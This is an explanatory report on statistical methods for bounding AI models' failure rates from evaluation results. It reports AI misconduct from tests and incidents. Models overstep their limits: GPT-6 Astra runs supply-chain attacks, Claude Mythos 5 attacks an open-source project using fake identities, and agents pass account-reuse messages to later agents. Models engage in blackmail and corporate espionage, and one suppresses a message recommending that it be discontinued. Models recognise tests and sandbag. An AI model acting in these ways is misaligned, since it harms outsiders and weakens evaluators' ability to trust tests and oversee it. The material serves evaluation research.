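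Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra carried its out-of-scope actions through to a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. GPT-5.5, the oldest model in the comparison, never did so, but it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios.

The five runs of a scenario are correlated, so this comparison has a design effect too. In the worst case, all five runs turn out the same way, and each model has only 100 independent results instead of 500. Sol's record would then be about 6 failures in 100, with an upper bound of just under 12%. Astra's rate was more than twice that bound. A difference as large as 29 against 6 failures in 100 would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times, so the two models do differ on this test. An evaluator who had used Sol's record to bound Astra's failure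 rate would have been wrong, even though the models share a developer and took the same test.

Ten of the 100 scenarios were selected because they had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing, which could exaggerate its lead over Sol. The effect seems small. Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If its overall rate of 29.2% is 146 of 500 runs, leaving out the ten scenarios lowers that rate only to about 27%.

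But the rates depend heavily on the set-up. When AISI added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra's attacks on the ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Souly and colleagues think some of the behaviour may have occurred because the model noticed the simulation. But some runs reached the end of their budget before an attack could finish, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. The 29.2% is therefore best read as a comparison with Sol under the same conditions, not as an estimate of how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards would probably block much of this behaviour.

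GPT-5.5's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Ruling out a failure rate as high as Sol's 6.3% takes 47 clean, independent runs. Five runs of one scenario aren't independent, so more than 47 runs would be needed in practice.

OpenAI's own scope test gave the opposite ranking, with 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. Such a large difference is surprising because the two tests are so similar. Perhaps OpenAI improved Astra in the kinds of situation that its own test covers, but the improvement didn't extend to AISI's scenarios. A bound based on older models can be too low for a newer model on one test and far too high on another.

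### Fitting a trend instead

A reasonable reply is that evaluators don't need exchangeable models if they can see where the models are heading. They could plot failures against capability or release date, fit a curve and read off the value for the next model. De Finetti himself worked on weaker forms of exchangeability that allow for known differences between cases. In symbols, the evaluator might assume that

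log odds that model i fails = α + β × cᵢ + eᵢ,

where cᵢ is the model's capability, α and β describe the curve, and eᵢ is whatever the curve leaves unexplained. The models themselves no longer have to be exchangeable. It is enough that the leftovers e₁, e₂, … are, including the one for the next model.

This is an improvement when capability explains most of the differences between models. But the evaluator now has to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the last tested model. If the curve is wrong, the risk bound can be wrong even when the residuals are exchangeable.

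A forecast from AISI's two figures depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If each new release adds the same number of percentage points, the model after Astra should complete attacks in about 52% of runs. If each release multiplies the *odds* by the same factor, the figure is 72%. Multiplying the rate itself by the same factor would give 135%, which is impossible. If Astra's rate is already at a plateau, the next model's rate will stay near 29%.

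GPT-5.5's result helps a little in choosing a curve. A straight line through the other two models would give GPT-5.5 a negative rate, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by a constant factor gives it a rate of about 1%, which is consistent with finding no cases in a small set of scenarios. But a curve that rises just as steeply up to Astra and then levels off fits all three models equally well, and its predictions differ only for models that don't exist yet.

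In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, although it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. These results don't settle the matter, and they come from OpenAI's tests rather than AISI's, but they illustrate that the next model need not continue the change seen in the previous one.

A trend is least useful when no model has failed. Suppose 30 models of rising capability have all passed. If each model had a 1% chance of failing, the probability of this record would be 74%. If the chance of failing were zero up to the 30th model and 100% from the 31st onwards, the record would be certain. The data therefore fit the sudden jump slightly better than the constant 1% risk. Most people would still find the jump less plausible, but that is a belief about how AI behaviour develops, and the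 30 results do not support it. Zero Energy is an example of such a jump, from no successes to only successes.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by recording partial progress as well as passes and failures. Souly and colleagues noted how far each run got through a series of stages, from studying an outside target to attempting the attack itself. Even if no run completed an attack, successive models could reach the early stages more often, and evaluators could fit a trend to those rates.

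Evaluators can also test a trend by fitting it to the models released up to a certain date, predicting the results of later ones, and counting how often those results fall within the predicted range. A method that has repeatedly succeeded at this deserves more trust than one that merely fits the existing data. Even so, the trend will be too low if developers withhold bad results. Because of shared ancestry, 30 models from six families may also provide little more information about its slope than six unrelated models would.

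A trend cannot cover a behaviour that nobody has measured. AISI, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), says that a full assessment requires "spotting novel failures that have not occurred in prior models". In AISI's own test, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on the ten scenarios that most often led it out of scope. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. Sol and GPT-5.5 had never asked for permission, so their records contained no sign that a model might do this.

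## Differences between models within a class

Evaluators can know the average failure rate of a class exactly and still not know the failure rate of the next model, because models in the same class can differ. This is true even if the tested models are a random sample, the next model is exchangeable with them, and the evaluators have avoided selective records, shared ancestry and changes over time.

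### The same average from very different models

In a hypothetical uniform class of 100 models, every model fails 1% of trials. In a concentrated class of the same size, one model fails every trial and the other 99 never fail. If evaluators run the same number of trials on each model, the pooled failure rate is 1% in both classes.

A company that picks a model at random from either class has a 1% chance of seeing a failure on the first request. Over 1,000 requests, a company that picks from the uniform class should expect about ten failures and is almost certain to see at least one. If it picks from the concentrated class, it has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of seeing 1,000. An upper bound of 1% on the class average would be correct for both classes, even though the worst model in the concentrated class fails on every request.

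If nothing distinguishes the models in advance, they are exchangeable in both classes. De Finetti's theorem then lets an evaluator treat the models in a large class as independent draws from some unknown distribution of failure rates, but it doesn't limit how widely those rates vary.

With only one trial per model, evaluators can't tell whether a class is uniform or concentrated. A model drawn at random from either class has a 1% chance of failing its only trial, so the two records will look alike. A second trial distinguishes the classes, because a model that failed the first will fail again 1% of the time in the uniform class and every time in the concentrated one.

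An average over trials can hide a concentration of failures in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found these four and no others of similar severity, or about one in 120 million. An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cybersecurity test found three of the four, or one in 47,000. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a mistake in the set-up had connected the model to the internet. The rate in tests like those is presumably much higher than one in 120 million.

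### What an average does rule out

An average still limits how many models can be bad. Let m be the average failure rate in a class, and let s be the share of models with a failure rate of at least t. Those models contribute at least s × t to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So s × t ≤ m, which gives

s ≤ m / t.

This is Markov's inequality, and it requires no assumption about how the failure rates are distributed. The limits for an average of 1% are:

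| Failure rate of at least | Largest possible share of models |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

If the models in a class fail 1% of trials on average, up to a fifth of them could fail 5% of trials or more. The share reaches a fifth if one model in five fails exactly 5% of trials and the rest never fail. To guarantee that no more than 1% of models fail that often, a regulator would need the average failure rate to be 0.05% or lower.

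The inequality assumes the class average is known, but evaluators usually have only a bound on it. In the earlier example, 30 models each answered 520 prompts without a failure. If failure rates can differ between models in any way, the 95% upper bound on the class average is 9.5%, however many prompts each model answered, because a sample of 30 models from a class in which 9.5% always fail and the rest never do would still show no failures 5% of the time. The bound of 0.019% from counting all 15,600 trials holds only if every model has the same failure rate.

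Evaluators can do better if they also know how much the models differ. If σ is the standard deviation of the failure rates, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of models at or above t, for any t above the average, to

σ² / (σ² + (t − m)²).

If models fail 1% of trials on average, at most 20% of them can fail 5% of trials or more. If their failure rates also have a standard deviation of one percentage point, that limit falls to 5.9%.

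### Estimating the spread

The standard way to estimate the spread is to fit a hierarchical statistical model to the test results. It has the same form as the beta-binomial model used earlier for families of related AI models, except that each AI model takes the place of a family and its trials take the place of the siblings.

1. Each AI model i has its own failure rate, θᵢ, which is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters a and b.
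2. Given that rate, the number of failures xᵢ in nᵢ independent trials follows a binomial distribution. Any particular sequence with xᵢ failures has a probability of θᵢ^xᵢ × (1 − θᵢ)^(nᵢ − xᵢ).
3. The evaluator uses the results of all the models together to estimate a and b.

The average failure rate is μ = a/(a + b), and the variance of the failure rates is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). A large a + b means the models have similar failure rates.

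Statisticians call the third step empirical Bayes. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) recounts that Robbins proposed in the 1950s to approximate the best possible estimates from the observations, without knowing the distribution that the true values came from.

Suppose evaluators test 40 models on 100 trials each and record 160 failures, an average of 4%. The observed failure rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. If every model had a true rate of 4%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 2 points. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the true rates is about √(4.3² − 2²), or 3.8 points. Values of a close to 1 and b close to 24 give this average and spread.

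With a = 1 and b = 24, the share of models with a failure rate above t is (1 − t)^24. About 8% of models therefore have a failure rate above 10%, whereas Markov's inequality shows only that the share is at most 40%.

The example gives three different 95% intervals:

| Quantity | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Average failure rate, treating all 4,000 trials as independent | 3.4% to 4.6% |
| Average failure rate, allowing for differences between the 40 models | 2.6% to 5.4% |
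| Failure rate of the next model | 0.1% to 14.2% |

The last row is a prediction interval, and it is the one that matters to someone deciding about a new model. It is five times as wide as the interval above it. Testing 4,000 models instead of 40 would narrow the interval for the average to roughly 3.9% to 4.1%, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because models would still differ from one another as much as before. (It should really be a little wider, since a and b are themselves estimates.)

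The prediction interval also depends on the shape of the beta distribution. A class in which 199 of every 200 models fail 3.7% of trials and the remaining one fails 58% would have the same average and standard deviation as the example. Yet the beta distribution would put the chance of a model that bad at about one in a billion, when it is really one in 200. A random sample of 40 models would contain no bad ones about 82% of the time, and the evaluators would then conclude that the models hardly differ, however many trials they ran on each.

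If no model in the class fails during testing, the results don't show how much failure rates vary between models, so the evaluator has to estimate that variation from prior beliefs or from tests of some other behaviour.

### Partial pooling and the exceptional model

The hierarchical model can also improve the estimate for a model that has had a few tests of its own. One could use only its own failure rate, which is unreliable after a few trials, or only the class average, which ignores its results. Partial pooling combines them:

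estimated failure rate = (xᵢ + a) / (nᵢ + a + b).

This is a weighted average of the model's own rate and the class average, with the model's own rate weighted by nᵢ/(nᵢ + a + b). Laplace's rule of succession is the special case where a = b = 1. In the example, a + b is 25, so after 25 trials a model's own rate and the class average have equal weight.

| Failures in 25 trials | The model's own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
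|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 20% | 12% |
| 25 | 100% | 52% |

The first two rows look sensible. A model with no failures in 25 trials probably does fail sometimes, and one with five failures was probably somewhat unlucky, because true rates as high as 20% are rare in this class. If the models come from this beta distribution, the root-mean-square error is 3.8 percentage points using either the model's own rate or the class average, and 2.7 using partial pooling.

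Nobody who saw a model fail 25 times in a row would put its failure rate at 52%, the figure in the last row. The formula gives that answer because it assumes the model comes from a class in which almost no models fail that consistently. An evaluator who saw this result would reject the assumption, but the problem is easier to miss in less extreme cases.

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 20%, and a regulator will stop any model whose estimated rate is above 15%. After 25 trials, the model's observed rate exceeds the limit 77% of the time, but the partially pooled estimate exceeds it only 22% of the time. A regulator using partial pooling would therefore usually allow this model, even though partial pooling is more accurate on average. Partial pooling does stop fewer safe models, since a rule based on observed rates would stop about 1.7% of models with a true failure rate of 4%. But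 releasing a dangerous model is usually much worse than delaying a safe one, and the typical error doesn't reflect this because it weights overestimates and underestimates equally.

Using an upper limit instead of the estimate does not solve this problem. For a model with five failures in 25 trials, the hierarchical model gives a 95% upper limit of about 20%. Limits calculated this way are above the true failure rate 95% of the time when averaged over all the models in the class, but only about 58% of the time for a model whose true rate is 20%. Evaluators should therefore check their intervals separately for different true rates, as *Learning from a lot* (2017), a statistics paper on empirical Bayes, does in its simulations.

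Partial pooling is still the better method for estimating the rates of many ordinary models. Evaluators looking for an exceptional one should report each model's own results next to the pooled estimate. They also shouldn't pool a model with a class when they have reason to think it differs, for example because its developer used a new training method.

### The AI Security Institute's hierarchical models

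AISI has done much of the work of bringing these methods to AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for fitting hierarchical models to test results, even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. It uses a normal distribution for the log odds of success instead of a beta distribution for the success rate. It also puts prior distributions on the average and the spread, so the final intervals include uncertainty about both.

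In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two accuracies, with an interval wide enough to include both.

This example pools results across kinds of task for a single AI model. Evaluators could use the same structure for AI models within a class, and Luettgau and colleagues mention model families as one possible level, but evaluators would need to choose new priors. The prior in the example puts about 95% of its weight on a spread between domains of less than 0.2 in log odds, although the two domains turned out to be 1.8 apart. With thousands of answers, this barely distorted the estimates for each domain. For AI models with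 a typical failure rate of 4%, a spread of 0.2 would mean that 95% of them have rates between 2.7% and 5.8%. With this prior and only a few trials per model, an exceptional model's estimate would end up very close to the average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before using it, which should reveal the problem.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three other methods. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates as the amount of data changed. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Stability is useful when each run is expensive, but stable estimates can be inaccurate. A method that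 pulls every estimate towards the average will be stable even when one AI model is far from average.

AISI researchers have also applied the package to unwanted behaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an AI assistant could fail to send an email its user had requested. In another, it could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of each setting, such as whether the AI's goals conflicted with the humans' goals, and estimated how much each changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour.

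Many combinations of model and setting produced no unsanctioned behaviour, even after Järviniemi and colleagues had modified the settings to elicit it. They therefore gave each combination its own baseline in the analysis. When they pooled models, they assumed that each of the 12 features had the same effect in every model.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant material to a setting increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. It made almost no difference to Google's models and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. An average over all 23 models would combine these opposite effects and could give the wrong direction for any one model. They warn that comparisons between models are especially difficult because the models also differ in capability, training and awareness of being tested.

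### How much tested models differ

Reports that many models share a behaviour can hide large differences in how often each model shows it. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios where harmful actions would help them pursue their goals. According to Anthropic's summary, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces, systems from every major provider showed at least some willingness to take actions such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic concluded from this that the risk was not specific to one company's approach.

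That is a reasonable conclusion about whether the behaviour is widespread. It provides little information about any one model, since a model that blackmails in one trial out of a hundred and one that does so in almost every trial both show some willingness. Every model in the Gray Swan competition also failed at least once, but the highest failure rate was 17 times the lowest.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows a similar contrast with far fewer trials. AISI was testing whether seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer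 refused.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. The other two actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
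| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The pooled rate of 8% doesn't describe any of the three groups.

Even if all the runs had been independent, the gap between Mythos 5 and Sol would be only moderate evidence that Mythos 5 is more prone to bad runs. If the two models were equally prone, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of their ten bad runs by chance about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope. The true difference between the models could therefore be smaller than the observed 21% against 3%, and the 44 clean runs are weak evidence about the other five models, which had fewer than nine runs each on average.

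Anthropic's follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence of a difference. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript of the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Starting every model from the same point removes some of the differences between the original runs. But that point came from a run in which Mythos 5 had gone on to attack, which could have raised its rate. The 83% is also measured only from that point onwards, so it can't be compared with the 21% for complete runs.

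Successive versions of one model can differ almost as much. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor.

Models trained with the same recipe can still differ. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of some of the model's parameters and the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the random seed. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT for the same task, starting from the same pre-trained model and varying only these random choices. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. They then tested the copies on trickier questions, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited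 the doctor. Accuracy on questions of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and the questions tested grammar rather than safety, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a modern model. But the 100 copies had far more in common than the models in any class an evaluator is likely to use, and no one could have predicted from their nearly identical scores on the ordinary test how much they differed on the harder one.

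## What tests on the model itself add

An evaluator who knows only a model's class has to judge the model by that class's record. The record provides the prior, which is the probability that the model is unsafe before anyone tests it. Once the model has test results of its own, the evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to raise or lower that probability.

The evaluator converts the prior probability to odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the test result is if the model is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the model is safe:

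new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 changes nothing. The closer it is to zero, the more strongly the result favours safety.

### How much a clean run changes the odds

Suppose a model passes all n prompts of a benchmark. If an unsafe model would fail each prompt with probability p_u and a safe one with probability p_s, and the prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

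Kaur uses this formula to work out what a benchmark can establish. In most of the examples, Kaur assumes that a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, because 50% is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports.

In this example, a model is tested on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and has a 10% prior probability of being unsafe, taken from the invented class of 40 models in which 4 failed. A model that "failed" now means one with the higher failure rate, p_u. If unsafe models fail 1% of prompts and safe ones 0.5%, passing every prompt has a likelihood ratio of 0.073 and lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to 0.8%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 7.9%. At these lower rates, an unsafe model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a model is safe.

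The 10% came from the broadest of four possible classes for the new model, Y. After 520 clean prompts, the four classes give these probabilities that Y is unsafe:

| Reference class for Y | Prior | Rates of 1% and 0.5% | Rates of 0.1% and 0.05% | Rates of 0.01% and 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| The developer's models | 12.5% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Reasoning models | 30% | 3.0% | 24.8% | 29.5% |
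| The developer's reasoning models | 50% | 6.8% | 43.5% | 49.4% |

If unsafe models fail 1% of prompts, every reference class gives a risk below 7% after the test, so a regulator who accepts a 10% risk doesn't need to choose between them. If unsafe models fail only 0.01% of prompts, the test barely changes the estimates, and whether the risk is acceptable still depends on the class chosen.

We can measure the effect of the choice of class in clean prompts. Switching from the developer's reasoning models to all models divides the prior odds by nine. Getting the same effect from testing would take about 436 clean prompts at the 1% rate, about 4,400 at 0.1%, which is more than eight times the size of AdvBench, and about 44,000 at 0.01%.

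These figures depend on what counts as a safe model. If safe models never fail, a clean run is stronger evidence of safety, and the 7.9% becomes 6.2%. The figures also assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose the 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Under the beta-binomial model used earlier for families of AI models, a clean run then lowers the 10% prior to 1.8% instead of 0.8%.

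### The evidential ceiling

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, within a given testing budget, the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation. For a benchmark, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean run on as many prompts as the evaluators can afford. Call that number N, and let τ be the factor they want (0.5 to halve the odds, 0.1 to cut them tenfold). If safe models fail half as often as unsafe ones, a clean run can achieve this only when the unsafe failure rate is above roughly

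p_min = −2 × ln τ / N.

With 520 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds that the model's failure rate is above about 0.27%, and cut the odds tenfold for rates above about 0.89%. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur treats as the feasible maximum, the threshold for halving the odds is about one failure in 72,000. Evaluators need a different kind of evidence for rarer failures.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. This regulator should approve a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 clean prompts at the 1% rate, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Starting from a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, it takes 478, 4,813 and about 48,000. A more favourable reference class therefore roughly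 halves the number of prompts needed, but the rarest of these harms still require far more than current benchmarks contain. The largest of the eight benchmarks in Kaur's sample has 2,100 prompts.

Kaur also finds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At the 1% rate with 520 prompts, it carries 1.4 times as much, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because at that rate both results favour safety. An unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and a safe one between two and three times, so a model that fails only once looks more like a safe one, and the 10% prior falls to 1.6%. At the 0.1% rate, one failure raises it to 14.6%. (A failure that others can reproduce also settles whether the model is capable of the harmful output at all, which a clean run can't do.)

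Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and Kaur acknowledges its limits. The mathematics is elementary and goes back to a 1983 medical paper. Developers publish few failure rates, so Kaur had to assume them. The conclusion that benchmarks are adequate for rates near 1% and inadequate for rates near 0.01% holds for any plausible assumption, but the exact percentages depend on the rates assumed. Kaur also leaves open whether attackers who adapt their prompts as they go could find rare failures more efficiently than the formula allows.

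### Positive controls

Adaptive attacks fit the same framework if each whole attack counts as one trial. When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous response, the prompts aren't independent. Kaur calls the whole sequence a campaign. The two failure rates in the formula then become the chances that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one.

If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single unsuccessful campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and lowers the 10% prior to 1.2%. That is as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. But if campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, an unsuccessful campaign lowers the prior only to 6.9%. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make a good test, because attackers who can break almost any model provide little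 information about which ones are dangerous.

Evaluators can't measure the 90% detection rate on Y because they don't know whether Y is unsafe. They have to measure it on a positive control, a model known to have the unwanted property. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the property in them. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much passing a test lowers the probability that a model is unsafe.

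The reference-class problem also applies here, because the control is another model. Suppose evaluators have three control models and a campaign succeeds against each one. Three successes out of three give an exact lower bound of 37% on the detection rate among models like these, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 37% and campaigns still succeed against 10% of safe models, an unsuccessful campaign against Y lowers the probability that Y is unsafe from a prior of 10% to only 7.2%. More campaigns against the same three controls wouldn't raise the 37% bound.

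Even the 37% depends on the assumption that Y, if unsafe, is unsafe in a similar way to the controls. That is doubtful if researchers made the controls by deliberately training a model to misbehave, since the resulting fault could be cruder and easier to find than one that arises by accident. The success rate against safe models is even harder to measure, as Kaur acknowledges, because someone first has to establish that a model is safe.

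### Models that recognise a test

A positive control is also misleading if Y behaves differently when tested and the control doesn't. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations as real use or evaluations, labelled almost 100% of the material from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real user traffic.

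The tests OpenAI names are coding benchmarks made up mainly of synthetic examples, so the figure may differ for safety prompts. It also measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can might still behave the same way. There is less evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason, before answering, about what an evaluator would like or whether anyone will catch them misbehaving. In 2025 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published evidence that language models can strategically underperform on evaluations, but it doesn't establish how often released models do so without being told to.

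Recognition can also make a model look worse, as it may have done when GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets in AISI's test.

The worrying case for a regulator is an unsafe model that behaves well when it recognises a test. Suppose it fails 1% of ordinary prompts, but recognises half of the test prompts and never fails on those. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.5%, the same as a safe model's, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and 520 clean prompts are no evidence at all. If every unsafe model recognised every test prompt, only safe models would ever fail one, and 520 clean prompts would raise the probability that the model is unsafe from the 10% prior to 60%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that we can't interpret a pass without knowing how unsafe models behave under test.

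A longer test doesn't help if the model recognises the whole test rather than just individual prompts. Suppose safe models never fail, and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of noticing the test at the start and behaving well throughout. The likelihood ratio of a clean run then can't fall below 0.2, so a clean run can't lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 10% to less than 2.2%, whether the test has 520 prompts or 520,000. Kaur makes the general point that if all of a model's responses follow from one decision about how to behave, that decision limits how much evidence they can provide, however many there are. To estimate the 20%, evaluators would again have to study other models.

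### Estimating one model's rate directly

Bounding a failure rate at one in a million by ordinary sampling takes about three million trials without a failure. Several groups have looked for ways to learn more from each test of a single model.

A prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful response even if no harmful response appears when evaluators try it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many responses, or calculate the probability of one particular response from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest in the test.

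Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The extrapolation relies on the highest values lying roughly on a straight line when log(−log Q(n)) is plotted against log n. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, it will be 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then produce a harmful response about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced none.

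To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write many requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then made forecasts for four models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of forecasts for the single worst prompt, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. These forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

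Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, since this takes little compute. But a model can give the same harmful information in many other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues instead estimate the probability that a given prompt produces *any* response that a judge (another language model) rates as harmful.

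They use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. First they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it more willing to comply. They sample responses from this version, where harmful ones are common, and then correct for the exaggeration by weighting each harmful response by

probability under the original model / probability under the version sampled from.

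Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful response one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, so each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001. If the response turns up 50 times in 500 samples from the unsafe version, the estimate is 50 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in 100,000, which matches the original's rate. Ordinary sampling would need several hundred thousand responses to estimate that rate with any accuracy.

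Angell and colleagues showed that testing one response per request can miss harmful behavior that appears over many attempts. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

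That comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful responses. It therefore supports the method for rates around one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but it can't confirm the lowest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion. Importance sampling can also miss kinds of harmful response that the original model gives but the unsafe version rarely gives. Because it requires a model's weights, outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

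Both methods produce estimates without guarantees. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) provides a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The method explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the method adds the probability of that branch to a running total. The true probability can't be lower than this total, because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

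The guarantee is real, but a regulator needs the opposite one. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive. With its most random setting and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the method proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least about one in 2.4 million. The upper bound came from ordinary sampling, and it was 5.2%. A larger budget would narrow that range, but only as fast as the usual formula for clean trials allows. The new method can prove that a model is not perfectly safe, and it can't prove that the risk is small. (In this experiment, "harmful" also meant only that the answer contained one of three listed phrases.)

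### From a class of models to a class of prompts

Each of these methods measures a rate for particular prompts. Nazeri and colleagues fix a single prompt. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the ones users will send come from the same distribution, and they designed their experiments so that this was true. Angell and colleagues also accurately forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts. But they had divided 25 rewordings of each request at random between the test set and the "unseen" set, so the unseen prompts were largely new wordings of requests they had already tested.

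Benchmark prompts can differ from what real users send. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. On a measure of word similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the users' messages, and a measure based on meaning gave nearly the same result. The messages came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intend. But a clean run on one set of prompts doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless something connects the two.

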